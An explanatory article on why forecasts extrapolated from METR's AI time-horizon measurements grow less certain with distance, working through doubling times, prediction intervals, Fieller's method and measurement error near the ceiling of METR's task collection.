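# Why forecasts of AI capability trends grow less certain the further ahead they reach

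## What is being extrapolated, and what an interval around it means

AI capability forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do at a future date, or when they will first be able to do a particular thing. One common method is extrapolation, in which a forecaster fits a curve to past measurements and extends it beyond the last data point. The best-known series of measurements comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks AI systems can complete. In METR's data, that length has grown roughly exponentially since 2019.

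Forecasters want to know the crossing date, the date on which the extrapolated trend reaches a chosen target, because it determines how long there is to prepare. For example, a developer that has promised safeguards before its systems gain some dangerous ability has until that date to build them. The range around any estimated crossing date widens with the forecast distance, which is how far the forecast extends beyond the data, measured in calendar time or remaining doublings. Errors in the starting level, the growth rate and the assumed shape of the curve all contribute to the width of this range.

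### From timed people to a time horizon

METR measures an AI's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task at which the AI has a given predicted chance of success (50% unless stated otherwise). A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing financial trades takes eight hours.

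Professionals with about five years' experience on average first attempt the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. (The geometric mean of n times is the nth root of their product, so one very slow attempt raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average.) Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the 228 tasks in the enlarged collection METR adopted in January 2026 have no usable timing and use an expert's estimate instead.

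Then the AI attempts the same tasks, several times each, with software tools for acting on a computer. Each run counts as a success or a failure. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the length of a task into a probability of success:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the AI's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is exactly one half, so h is the 50% point. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.6. With that β, an AI with a two-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and about 35% of the time on four-hour tasks.

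Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, define the time horizon more generally as the inverse of the success curve. It takes a probability of success and gives the corresponding task length. This works only if success becomes steadily less likely as tasks get longer, which they assume.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the AI can work alone. On tasks it completes, an AI agent is usually several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the AI's chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a measured horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.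 The human times are for someone skilled but new to the project, closer to a freelancer on the first day than to the person who wrote the code.

### A straight line that means doubling

Every AI that METR tests now has a horizon and a release date. METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against the date and fits a straight line through the frontier models, those at the leading edge when they came out. In base 2, one unit up the vertical axis is one doubling, and the line is

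log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + (t − t₀) / d

where H₀ is the horizon on the starting date t₀. Undoing the logarithm gives H(t) = H₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/d). Whenever d days pass, the horizon doubles, so d is the doubling time and the slope of the line is 1/d. Equal stretches of time multiply the horizon by equal factors, wherever on the line one starts, and that is exponential growth. With d at 131 days, the slope is 0.0076 doublings a day, or 2.8 a year, and the horizon grows 6.9-fold in a year.

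Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential pattern is an empirical finding rather than a result of the measurement method. Kwa and colleagues estimated horizons of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025, a difference of almost twelve doublings. Their fitted doubling time was 207 days.

### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

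Kwa and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days for the 207-day doubling time. A confidence interval is a range for an estimated quantity, such as the doubling time or the height of the fitted line on some date. They calculated theirs by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random and repeating the analysis. They drew families of related tasks, then tasks within those families, then single runs, with some drawn more than once and others not at all. They then refitted every horizon and the line through them, and repeated the whole process 10,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times. It shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks METR happened to have and how the runs happened to go.

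In January 2026 METR published new estimates using the 228-task collection, known as Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). The original collection of 170 tasks, from March 2025, is TH1. The last column of the table below converts each doubling time into growth over 365 days.

| Period of the trend | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | about 196 days | 162–223 days (from TH1) | 3.6-fold |
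| Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | none published | 17-fold |

For the first row, METR joined the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new ones, because it did not retest those three models on the new tasks. The row's interval comes from the older fit alone.

The rows differ by more than their intervals would suggest. The second row's estimate of 131 days is well outside the first row's interval, and the third row's 89 days is outside both. Each interval is calculated by resampling tasks within a fixed period, which can't show whether the pace changed during that period. A forecaster who picks one row is also choosing a period, and the row's interval doesn't include the uncertainty that choice adds. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) gives the newest estimate,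 a doubling time of about 3.6 months (some 110 days), or tenfold growth in a year.

Within a given period, the slope is fairly robust, more so than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, accounting for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

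A prediction interval is a range for a future observation, such as the horizon that METR will measure for a model released next spring. It has to be wider than the confidence interval for the line on the same date, because single models land above or below the line even when the line is right. If the two errors are independent, their variances add:

(spread of a new observation)² = (spread of the line)² + (scatter around the line)²

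Suppose, for illustration, that the height of the trend line on some date has a standard error of 0.3 doublings and that models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings. Combining the two gives a standard error of 0.5 doublings for predicting a new model. The 95% interval then extends a factor of 1.5 either way for the line and a factor of about 2 for a new model. More data would reduce the uncertainty in the line but not the scatter, which comes from real differences between models and from noise in measuring each one.

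METR's published bands are confidence intervals, with no added allowance for that scatter. Both sorts of interval are usually computed on the assumption that the straight line continues. Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their own uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to doubts about how well the tasks represent real work, neither of which their calculated range includes.

### An interval on the level and an interval on the date

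A forecaster can fix a date and give a range for the level, or fix a level and give a range for the date. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, fixed the date at the end of that year and forecast the longest 50% horizon. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40. Kwa and colleagues fixed the level at a horizon of 167 hours. Their discussion gives an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030 for the release of an AI with that horizon, although their introduction gives mid-2031 as the later end.

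Both ranges can be read from the same graph, with dates on the horizontal axis and the time horizon on the vertical axis, where each gridline is double the one below. The fitted line rises inside a band that widens past the last data point. At a chosen date, the level interval runs from the band's lower edge to its upper edge. For a chosen target, the date interval runs from the date when the upper edge reaches the target to the later date when the lower edge does.

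If a level never falls, percentiles for the level on a given date convert exactly into percentiles for the date it reaches a given value. The frontier horizon never falls, because it is the longest that any AI has reached so far. "The frontier reaches 40 hours by the end of 2026" and "the crossing date for 40 hours is no later than the end of 2026" describe the same event, so they have the same probability. Cotra's 80th percentile for the end of 2026 was 40 hours, which left a 20% chance of more, so that date was the 20th percentile of the crossing date for 40 hours. Cotra's 20th percentile was 15 hours, so the same date was the 80th percentile of the crossing date for 15 hours.

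There is also a quick conversion for widths. If the slope is known, the edges of the band run parallel to the line, and

width in days = width in doublings × doubling time

Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours spans 1.4 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that is 185 days, so the range for the level corresponds to a range of about six months for the date. The same range for the level produces a wider range of dates when growth is slower: about nine months at a doubling time of 196 days, compared with about four months at 89 days.

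When the slope is also uncertain, the edges of the interval spread apart over time, and converting doublings to months is only approximate. The lower edge is flatter, so it reaches the target later and extends the date interval on the late side. A forecast that is symmetric in doublings can therefore be quite lopsided in months.

### A forecast from January 2026

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in METR's January 2026 results (TH1.1), at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days. Newer models have since gone far past 320 minutes, so later measurements can test a forecast that someone could have made from these figures at the time.

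The target here is the 167 hours that Kwa and colleagues used, roughly one month of a person's working time. They chose it for two reasons. First, the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for the task would exceed human performance at tasks such as writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Second, a new employee needs about a month to become useful, so an AI with that horizon might pick up the context of a job as a new hire does. Both reasons concern work in general, but the horizon in the forecast is for software and research tasks, with a 50% chance of success.

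The distance in doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between target and start. In minutes, 167 hours is 10,020, and

log₂(10,020 / 320) = 4.97

At 131 days each, 4.97 doublings take 651 days. That puts the crossing date in early September 2027, counting from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. To keep the arithmetic simple, this calculation starts from that model's measured value. A full fit would start from the trend line's value on the release date.

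METR has published a warning against relying on such a point estimate, written by one of the 2025 paper's main authors. The older TH1 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the author had no idea whether the "true" horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The author thought it more important to estimate the slope of the trend and the date when it reaches 167 hours. In the January 2026 forecast, that date depends on a starting level between 170 and 729 minutes and a doubling time between 107 and 161 days.

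## How an error in the doubling time grows with distance

The easiest case for a forecaster is exponential growth in the time horizon at a pace that never changes. The curve then has the right shape, so errors can come only from the height of the trend line, its slope and the scatter of individual models around it. The forecast still becomes less precise the further ahead it reaches, and far from the data almost all of the lost precision comes from error in the slope.

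### The standard error of a forecast

Let t be a model's release date in years and y the base-2 logarithm of its horizon. Ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, always puts the line through the average date t̄ and the average log-horizon ȳ. The forecast for a later date t* is therefore

ŷ(t*) = ȳ + b × (t* − t̄)

where b is the fitted slope in doublings a year. Suppose there are n models, and each lands above or below the true line by an independent random amount with standard deviation s. The variance of ȳ is then s²/n, as for any average. The variance of b is s²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances (tᵢ − t̄)² of the release dates from their average. An error in b moves the forecast by that error times (t* − t̄), so the slope contributes a variance of s² × (t* − t̄)²/Sxx. The errors in ȳ and b are uncorrelated, which means their variances simply add. A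 new model also has scatter of its own, with variance s². The square root of the total is

standard error = s × √(1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)²/Sxx)

The 1 under the square root accounts for the new model's scatter, 1/n for uncertainty in the line's level, and the other fraction for uncertainty in its slope. Only the slope term depends on the date.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. The exact multiplier is 2.26 for 11 models and 2.78 for six. It comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of models, as in the formula on Penn State's course page *Prediction Interval for a New Response*.

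An error in the slope has little effect on predictions near the middle of the data. The University of Wisconsin's *Prediction Intervals* gives an example that uses a sample of 50 zip codes to predict lottery sales in a zip code of 10,000 people, which is close to the sample's average population of 9,311. The scatter around the fitted line is $3,792 and the prediction's standard error is $3,830, so uncertainty about the line adds only 1%.

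Capability forecasts always start from the edge of the data. The table below uses invented but realistic data for 11 frontier models spread evenly over 2.7 years, about the time between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a scatter of 0.4 doublings. This spacing gives an Sxx of 8.0. All errors are in doublings.

| Years after the last model | Scatter | Level | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
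| 0 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 1.60 | 1.66 |

Beyond about a year and a half after the last model, the slope contributes more error to the forecast than the scatter does. By ten years it contributes nearly all of the error, and from there the interval widens almost exactly in proportion to distance. Spreading the same number of models over twice as many years would halve the slope's error. Including GPT-2 in the fit helps by lengthening the period covered, but it assumes that 2019 and 2025 belong to the same trend.

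Penn State attaches conditions to the formula, and a capability forecast breaks at least two of them. The new date should lie within the range the line was meant to describe, and a forecast lies outside it by definition. The errors should also be independent, but METR tests all its models on the same tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025; the paper's first title) reports an R² of at least 0.96 for 12 frontier models, meaning that the line accounts for at least 96% of the variation in log-horizon. If the errors were independent, these figures would imply a standard error of at most 6.5% of the slope, but the interval calculated by redrawing tasks implies about 9%. If the long tasks in a collection happen to be unusually easy for AIs, the whole line tilts without any model moving away from it, so the scatter s doesn't reflect the error.

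### From doublings to hours

An interval that widens steadily in doublings widens exponentially in hours. Take the two ends of METR's January 2026 interval, 107 and 161 days, and start both lines from the 320 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5. After T days the lines are

T × (1/107 − 1/161) doublings

apart, or 1.14 doublings for every year. Two raised to that power is the ratio between the fast forecast and the slow one.

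| Time after November 2025 | Horizon at 161 days | At 131 days | At 107 days | Fast end ÷ slow end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 26 hours | 37 hours | 57 hours | 2.2 |
| 2 years | 124 hours | 254 hours | 604 hours | 4.9 |
| 4 years | 2,860 hours | 12,100 hours | 68,300 hours | 24 |

The ratio of the high forecast to the low one doubles every 319 days. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the four-year forecast ranges from tasks that take about 1.4 years to tasks that take 34 years, and most plans that suit one end of that range would not suit the other.

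An error in the starting level stays proportionally the same however far ahead the forecast reaches. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 is wide, at 170 to 729 minutes, mainly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The upper end is 4.3 times the lower end on the day of release, and the ratio is the same four years later. After a little under two years, uncertainty about the doubling time adds more to the forecast's range than uncertainty about the starting level does.

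### The error in a crossing date

For dates the arithmetic is gentler. If the target is k doublings away and each takes D days, the crossing date is k × D days after the start. An error of one day in D moves it by k days, and an error of one doubling in k moves it by D days. If the two errors are independent,

var(k × D) ≈ k² × var(D) + D² × var(k)

The approximation leaves out var(k) × var(D), which is tiny here.

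For the forecast from January 2026, k is 4.97 and D is 131 days. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the range of 107 to 161 days gives D a standard deviation of 13.8 days. Multiplying by k converts this to a standard deviation of 69 days in the forecast date. The range of 170 to 729 minutes spans 2.1 doublings, which gives k a standard deviation of 0.54, or 70 days when multiplied by D. The combined standard deviation is 98 days (the square root of 69² + 70²), so the 95% interval is about 650 ± 190 days from November 2025, or from the end of February 2027 to the middle of March 2028.

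The figures 69 and 70 are nearly equal only because of the target chosen. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will start to make their own software, extended METR's trend to a working day, week, month and year. Here are the same four targets with the January 2026 figures.

| Target | Doublings to go | Central estimate | From the slope | From the level | Combined | 95% range |
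|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.6 | 77 days | 8 days | 70 days | 71 days | ± 139 days |
| 40 hours | 2.9 | 381 days | 40 days | 70 days | 81 days | ± 158 days |
| 167 hours | 5.0 | 651 days | 69 days | 70 days | 98 days | ± 192 days |
| 2,000 hours | 8.6 | 1,120 days | 118 days | 70 days | 137 days | ± 269 days |

The date range for the eight-hour target starts before the release of Claude Opus 4.5. This is consistent with METR's interval for that model, which already included eight hours. Beyond about five doublings, the slope becomes the main source of uncertainty, and the date range widens nearly in proportion to the distance.

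Forecasters therefore care much more about the pace of growth than about the current level. Kwa and colleagues gave an example that starts from OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, and assumes a doubling time of 218 days. Reaching a horizon of 167 hours would then take eight doublings, or 4.8 years. Doubling the doubling time would delay that date by another 4.8 years, while halving o1's horizon would delay it by only 0.6 years. Even a tenfold error in every measurement would shift the arrival date by only about two years, according to METR's summary of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so with a doubling time of 131 days the shift would be about 14 months.

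### Errors that push the same way

The figure of 98 days is correct only if the errors in k and D are independent, but they aren't, because METR estimates both from the same tasks. If its long tasks are too easy for AIs, METR overestimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, which makes k too small. The line is also too steep, which makes D too small, and both errors move the forecast date earlier. To account for the correlation, the variance formula needs another term, 2 × k × D × cov(k, D). With a correlation of 0.5, the combined standard deviation is 120 days instead of 98, and with a perfect correlation it is 139.

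Another reason is that the regression formula measures distance from t̄, the one date at which errors in the level and the slope are uncorrelated. If a forecaster starts from the newest model instead, the two errors are correlated, because a newest model that happens to sit too high also raises the slope.

Some shared errors do less harm. Kwa and colleagues point out that a sample of easy tasks raises the horizons of all the models together, so they trust the slope more than any single horizon. If the tasks are equally too easy at every length, the whole line rises but D doesn't change. The slope becomes less accurate when the short tasks and the long ones are off by different amounts.

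Something like this happened when METR changed its task collection in January 2026. METR reported that the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A forecaster using the old figures (289 minutes and 165 days) would have put the crossing date for 167 hours about 845 days after November 2025, in March 2028. The new figures bring it forward by more than six months, or about two of the standard deviations calculated above. METR had kept 155 of its 170 original tasks, though the two fits also used slightly different sets of models.

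The early end of the trend line is still uncertain. When Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible success curve, the horizons of six AIs between 2 and 15 minutes changed substantially, some moving outside METR's 95% intervals. In the example with 11 evenly spaced models, a one-doubling error in the oldest model's horizon alone changes the slope by 0.17 doublings a year. That is about 6% of METR's pace, enough to move the crossing date by about 40 days.

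Redrawing tasks also leaves out the uncertainty from which models happened to be released. Malo and colleagues instead redrew the models 10,000 times, and they caution that their projections leave out the uncertainty in METR's task sample. Their doubling time since 2023 is 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154, almost as wide as METR's. If tasks and models each independently contribute a standard deviation of 13 or 14 days, the doubling time has a standard deviation of about 19 days, and the slope's share of the date error grows from 69 days to 95. The two sources probably overlap, since part of the scatter between models is measurement noise, so these figures are closer to an upper estimate. But ± 190 days still seems too narrow, even if growth is perfectly steady.

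### Why the late side is longer

The number of days to the target is the number of doublings needed divided by the slope, so uncertainty in the slope produces a range that extends further above the central estimate than below it. At 107 days per doubling, the 4.97 doublings take 532 days, which is 119 fewer than the central estimate. At 161 days per doubling, they take 800 days, which is 149 more. The imbalance grows as the slope becomes less certain. If the pace were 2.8 doublings a year, give or take 1.4, the central estimate would be 21 months and the range would run from 14 to 43 months.

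One way to account for the imbalance is to treat errors in the pace as ratios. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts METR's 131 days into a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year, with a range of 1.57 to 2.36, and gives it a log-normal distribution, which is symmetric in ratios. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days is nearly symmetric in this way, since 131 is 1.22 times 107 and 161 is 1.23 times 131.

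Statisticians call the general problem inverse prediction, and the classic solution is Fieller's method, from 1940. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, gives a short guide to it. The forecaster takes a candidate date, T years after the start, and works out the gap between the target and the line on that date, k − b × T. The date stays in the interval if the gap is small compared with its own standard error:

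|k − b × T| ≤ q × √(var(k) + T² × var(b) − 2T × cov(k, b))

Here q is about 2 for a 95% interval. On the graph of the trend, these are the dates when the band contains the target.

For the January 2026 forecast, again with the covariance set to zero, Fieller's method gives an interval of 482 to 878 days, or late March 2027 to late April 2028. It extends 169 days before the central estimate and 227 days after it. The variance formula gave 192 days on both sides because it uses a linear approximation (the Taylor or delta method), which always produces symmetric intervals. Fieller's interval is nearly the same width, but its ends fall three to five weeks later. Hirschberg, in slides for users of the statistics program Stata, notes that the methods agree when the denominator is more than about three times its standard error, and here the denominator is the slope, which is more than nine times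 its standard error.

When the slope is poorly known, the range of accepted dates may have no upper limit. As T grows, the left side of the inequality increases by b for each extra year and the right side by about q standard errors of b. If b is the smaller of the two, the right side stays larger however late the date. For a slope of 2.8 doublings a year with a standard error of 1.5, Fieller's method accepts every date from about ten months onward, while the delta method gives a range that ends after 3.7 years. (Fieller's method also accepts dates more than 35 years in the past, which correspond to a falling line that crossed the target long ago.) With a still noisier slope, Fieller's method can accept every date.

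An interval with no latest date is appropriate when the data can't rule out a flat line. Franz cites a theorem by Gleser and Hwang that any method that always returns a bounded interval can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence. This applies to the delta method and the ordinary bootstrap. It isn't a problem for METR's full series, whose slope is many times its standard error, but it may be for a trend fitted to four or five models. Forecasters who simulate crossing dates also have a reason to report medians. If the slope has a normal distribution, the ratio has no mean, and a few nearly flat draws can shift the simulated average by centuries.

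### METR's calculation for month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues used simulation to estimate the uncertainty in their forecast of when the horizon would reach 167 hours. For each source of noise, they perturbed the data 10,000 times and recorded the crossing dates. They resampled the tasks, runs and models, and multiplied each task's length by a random factor based on the spread in the human timings. They also tried ten combinations of analysis settings, which changed how much weight large families of tasks received and how strongly the fit limited extreme parameter values. Resampling tasks and runs produced most of the spread in crossing dates.

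The paper's forecast changed between its first version, from March 2025, and its third.

| | First version | Third version |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time (95% interval) | 212 days (171–249) | 207 days (166–240) |
| Central crossing date | late 2029 | mid-2029 |
| 80% interval | late 2028 to early 2031 | mid-2028 to mid-2030 |

The doubling time changed by only five days, which adds up to 40 days over about eight doublings, too little to explain a shift of around half a year. Most of the shift must come from a higher trend line. The longest horizon in the first version was 59 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the third version added o3, with 110 minutes.

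The third version's 80% interval is two years wide, which is wider than the variance formula gives. The middle of 2029 is about 7.4 doublings after o3's release. Using METR's intervals for the doubling time and o3's horizon, the formula gives a range of about 14 months if the two errors are independent and 20 months if they are perfectly correlated. Since tasks and runs accounted for most of the uncertainty in METR's simulation, the errors may be strongly correlated, but dates given only as "mid-2028" are too imprecise to be sure.

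Even an 80% interval two years wide leaves out what Kwa and colleagues called most of their uncertainty. If "most" means more than half of the variance, the full interval would be at least 2.8 years wide, because doubling a variance multiplies the width by 1.4. METR reported that fitting only the models from 2024 and 2025 brought the date forward by about 2.5 years, which is already outside the calculated range.

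In March 2025, METR was fairly confident only that the pace was around one to four doublings a year, a wider range than the 1.5 to 2.1 that corresponds to the first version's 95% interval. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, the time horizon would reach 167 hours at the beginning of 2027 with four doublings a year, or in the middle of 2032 with one.

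## Measurement error in the starting point and near the ceiling of the test

In the forecast from January 2026, about half of the variance in the crossing date comes from uncertainty in the starting level of 320 minutes. METR infers that level from an AI's successes and failures on a limited set of tasks, and the inference gets weaker as the level approaches the length of the longest tasks in the set.

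### How METR calculates the interval for one model

For each AI, METR chooses the horizon h and the slope β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. The AI usually attempts each task six to eight times. METR groups similar tasks into families, and the 228 tasks in TH1.1 form 79 families of one to 20 tasks each. Each task has a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks has four times the influence of a single-task family rather than 16 times.

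The interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws the data at three levels. METR describes the procedure in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a note by Alexander Barry. The steps are:

1. Draw 79 families at random from the 79, putting each one back after drawing it. On average about 29 families don't appear at all, while others appear twice or more.
2. Within each drawn family, redraw the tasks in the same way.
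3. Within each drawn task, redraw the AI's attempts.
4. Recalculate the weights, fit the logistic curve to the redrawn results and record the new h.
5. Repeat many times. The middle 95% of the recorded horizons is the interval.

METR draws families first because tasks within a family resemble each other. Redrawing the tasks one by one would treat 20 similar tasks as 20 independent pieces of evidence and make the interval too narrow.

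Further attempts at the same task add less information than new tasks do, and a tenth attempt adds much less than a new family of tasks. This is because an AI can mostly either do a task or not. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, whereas the fitted success rates would imply about 60% if attempts were independent.

Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in a horizon, often a factor of two in either direction. The interval accounts for that source, but not for errors in the human times or uncertainty about the shape of the success curve.

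### Why the interval widens near the ceiling

To locate the point where an AI succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. If an AI never failed, the results would set no upper limit on its horizon, since raising h would always make a perfect record more probable. The most capable models are close to that situation. The table compares four intervals that METR published in January 2026 with the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February.

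| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings | Width in days, at 131 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 minutes | 58–170 minutes | 1.6 | 203 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | 1.4 | 189 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | 2.0 | 267 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | 2.1 | 275 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 3.6 | 477 |

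According to Cotra, the collection had 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. As an illustration, if those five belonged to five different families, about 6% of the redraws would leave out at least four of them. Those redraws would contain much less evidence of failure on long tasks, so the fitted curve would reach 50% at a much longer task length. The top 2.5% of redraws determine the upper end of the interval, so a few unsolved tasks can have a large effect on it.

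The upper end of 66 hours is also an extrapolation, because no task in TH1.1 is longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged collection as nearly saturated. On 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, a threshold less than one doubling below the longest task.

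Barry found another sign that a few tasks can strongly affect the estimates. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out usually changes a model's 50% horizon by 5 to 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it cuts the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the model's improvement over Claude Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks, including one that Claude Opus 4.6 always solved and Claude Opus 4.5 always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop only reflects the small number of tasks. At a doubling time of 131 days, the difference between the two estimates equals 97 days of progress.

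Near the ceiling, a newer measurement can make a forecast less precise. Restarting the January 2026 forecast from Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, leaves 3.8 doublings to the 167-hour target. Because the target is closer, the slope's contribution to the error falls from 69 days to 52. But Claude Opus 4.6's wider interval raises the starting level's contribution from 70 days to 122, and by the variance formula the 95% range for the crossing date grows from ± 192 days to ± 260. This calculation treats that interval as symmetric in doublings, although it extends about twice as far upward as downward. Forecasters can reduce this error by starting from a line fitted to all the models and giving less weight to those with wide intervals.

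Adding long tasks to the test helps narrow the interval. Between TH1 and TH1.1, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks of TH1.1, and the upper end of its interval was 5.5 times its estimate.

### The assumed success curve

When an AI fails few long tasks, the estimate of its horizon depends more on the assumed shape of the success curve, and even on results for very short tasks. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks much shorter than the horizon. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, it predicts a 0.3% chance of failing a one-minute task. In practice AIs fail easy tasks more often than the curve predicts, and the fit penalizes each outcome by the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. One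 failure on a one-minute task therefore counts against this curve about as much as seven failures on ten-hour tasks.

A flatter fitted curve can reduce the penalty for failures on short tasks. But it also falls more slowly at the long end, where there are no tasks above 30 hours to constrain it, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Barry demonstrated this effect by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

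Barry also tried other ways of fitting the results. Some gave the curve a thicker tail, so that failures on easy tasks are less surprising, or capped the chance of success at 99.5%. Others minimized squared errors, which limits the influence of any single surprise, or averaged nearby tasks instead of using a fixed formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and about 2 in the 80% horizon. Most gave recent models a lower 50% horizon than METR's standard fit, by up to 35%, or about 81 days of progress. These changes mostly stay within the bootstrap interval, but they tend to go in the same direction, which points to bias and not just extra noise.

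To compare the methods, Barry left out one family at a time and predicted its results from the rest. A logistic curve with the same slope β for every AI did best. Apparently the data are too sparse to estimate a separate slope for each AI without adding more noise than information.

A logistic curve also can't fit its top and bottom separately, because it has only two parameters. As a result, an AI that improves on tasks it rarely solves can end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR (2026) acknowledged this in a January note on the limits of its method and suggested a more flexible curve that can only fall as tasks get longer. It had kept the logistic curve partly to keep the method easy to understand.

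The exponential trend doesn't depend on this choice of curve. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, noted that many other curves fit the success data reasonably well and still produce exponential growth.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit also mistakenly penalized steep slopes (a form of regularization), which made the curves too flat. According to Barry, the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, and correcting it reduced recent estimates by up to 20%. The 320-minute estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 predates the correction. Lowering that starting level by 20% would alone delay the predicted crossing date by 42 days.

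### Uncertain human times

Errors in the human times on the task list cause errors in every horizon. Barry estimated the errors in these times by comparing several people's times on the same task, and by comparing experts' estimates with later timings. About 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but METR had human timings for only five of its 31 longest tasks.

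Random errors in task length estimates don't cancel out among the longest tasks. If few tasks truly take 16 hours and many take four, a task listed at 16 hours is more likely to be an overestimated shorter task than an underestimated longer one. The longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than listed, and the AIs that solve them get horizons that are too long. Capping every task at eight hours lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%.

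Barry also used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds noise to the human times, measures how the horizon changes and extends that relationship back to zero noise. The method reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. The estimate is rough, and Barry could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60% for frontier models. After the adjustment, four success curves gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, much closer together than before. Some of the disagreement between curves may therefore come from errors in the human times.

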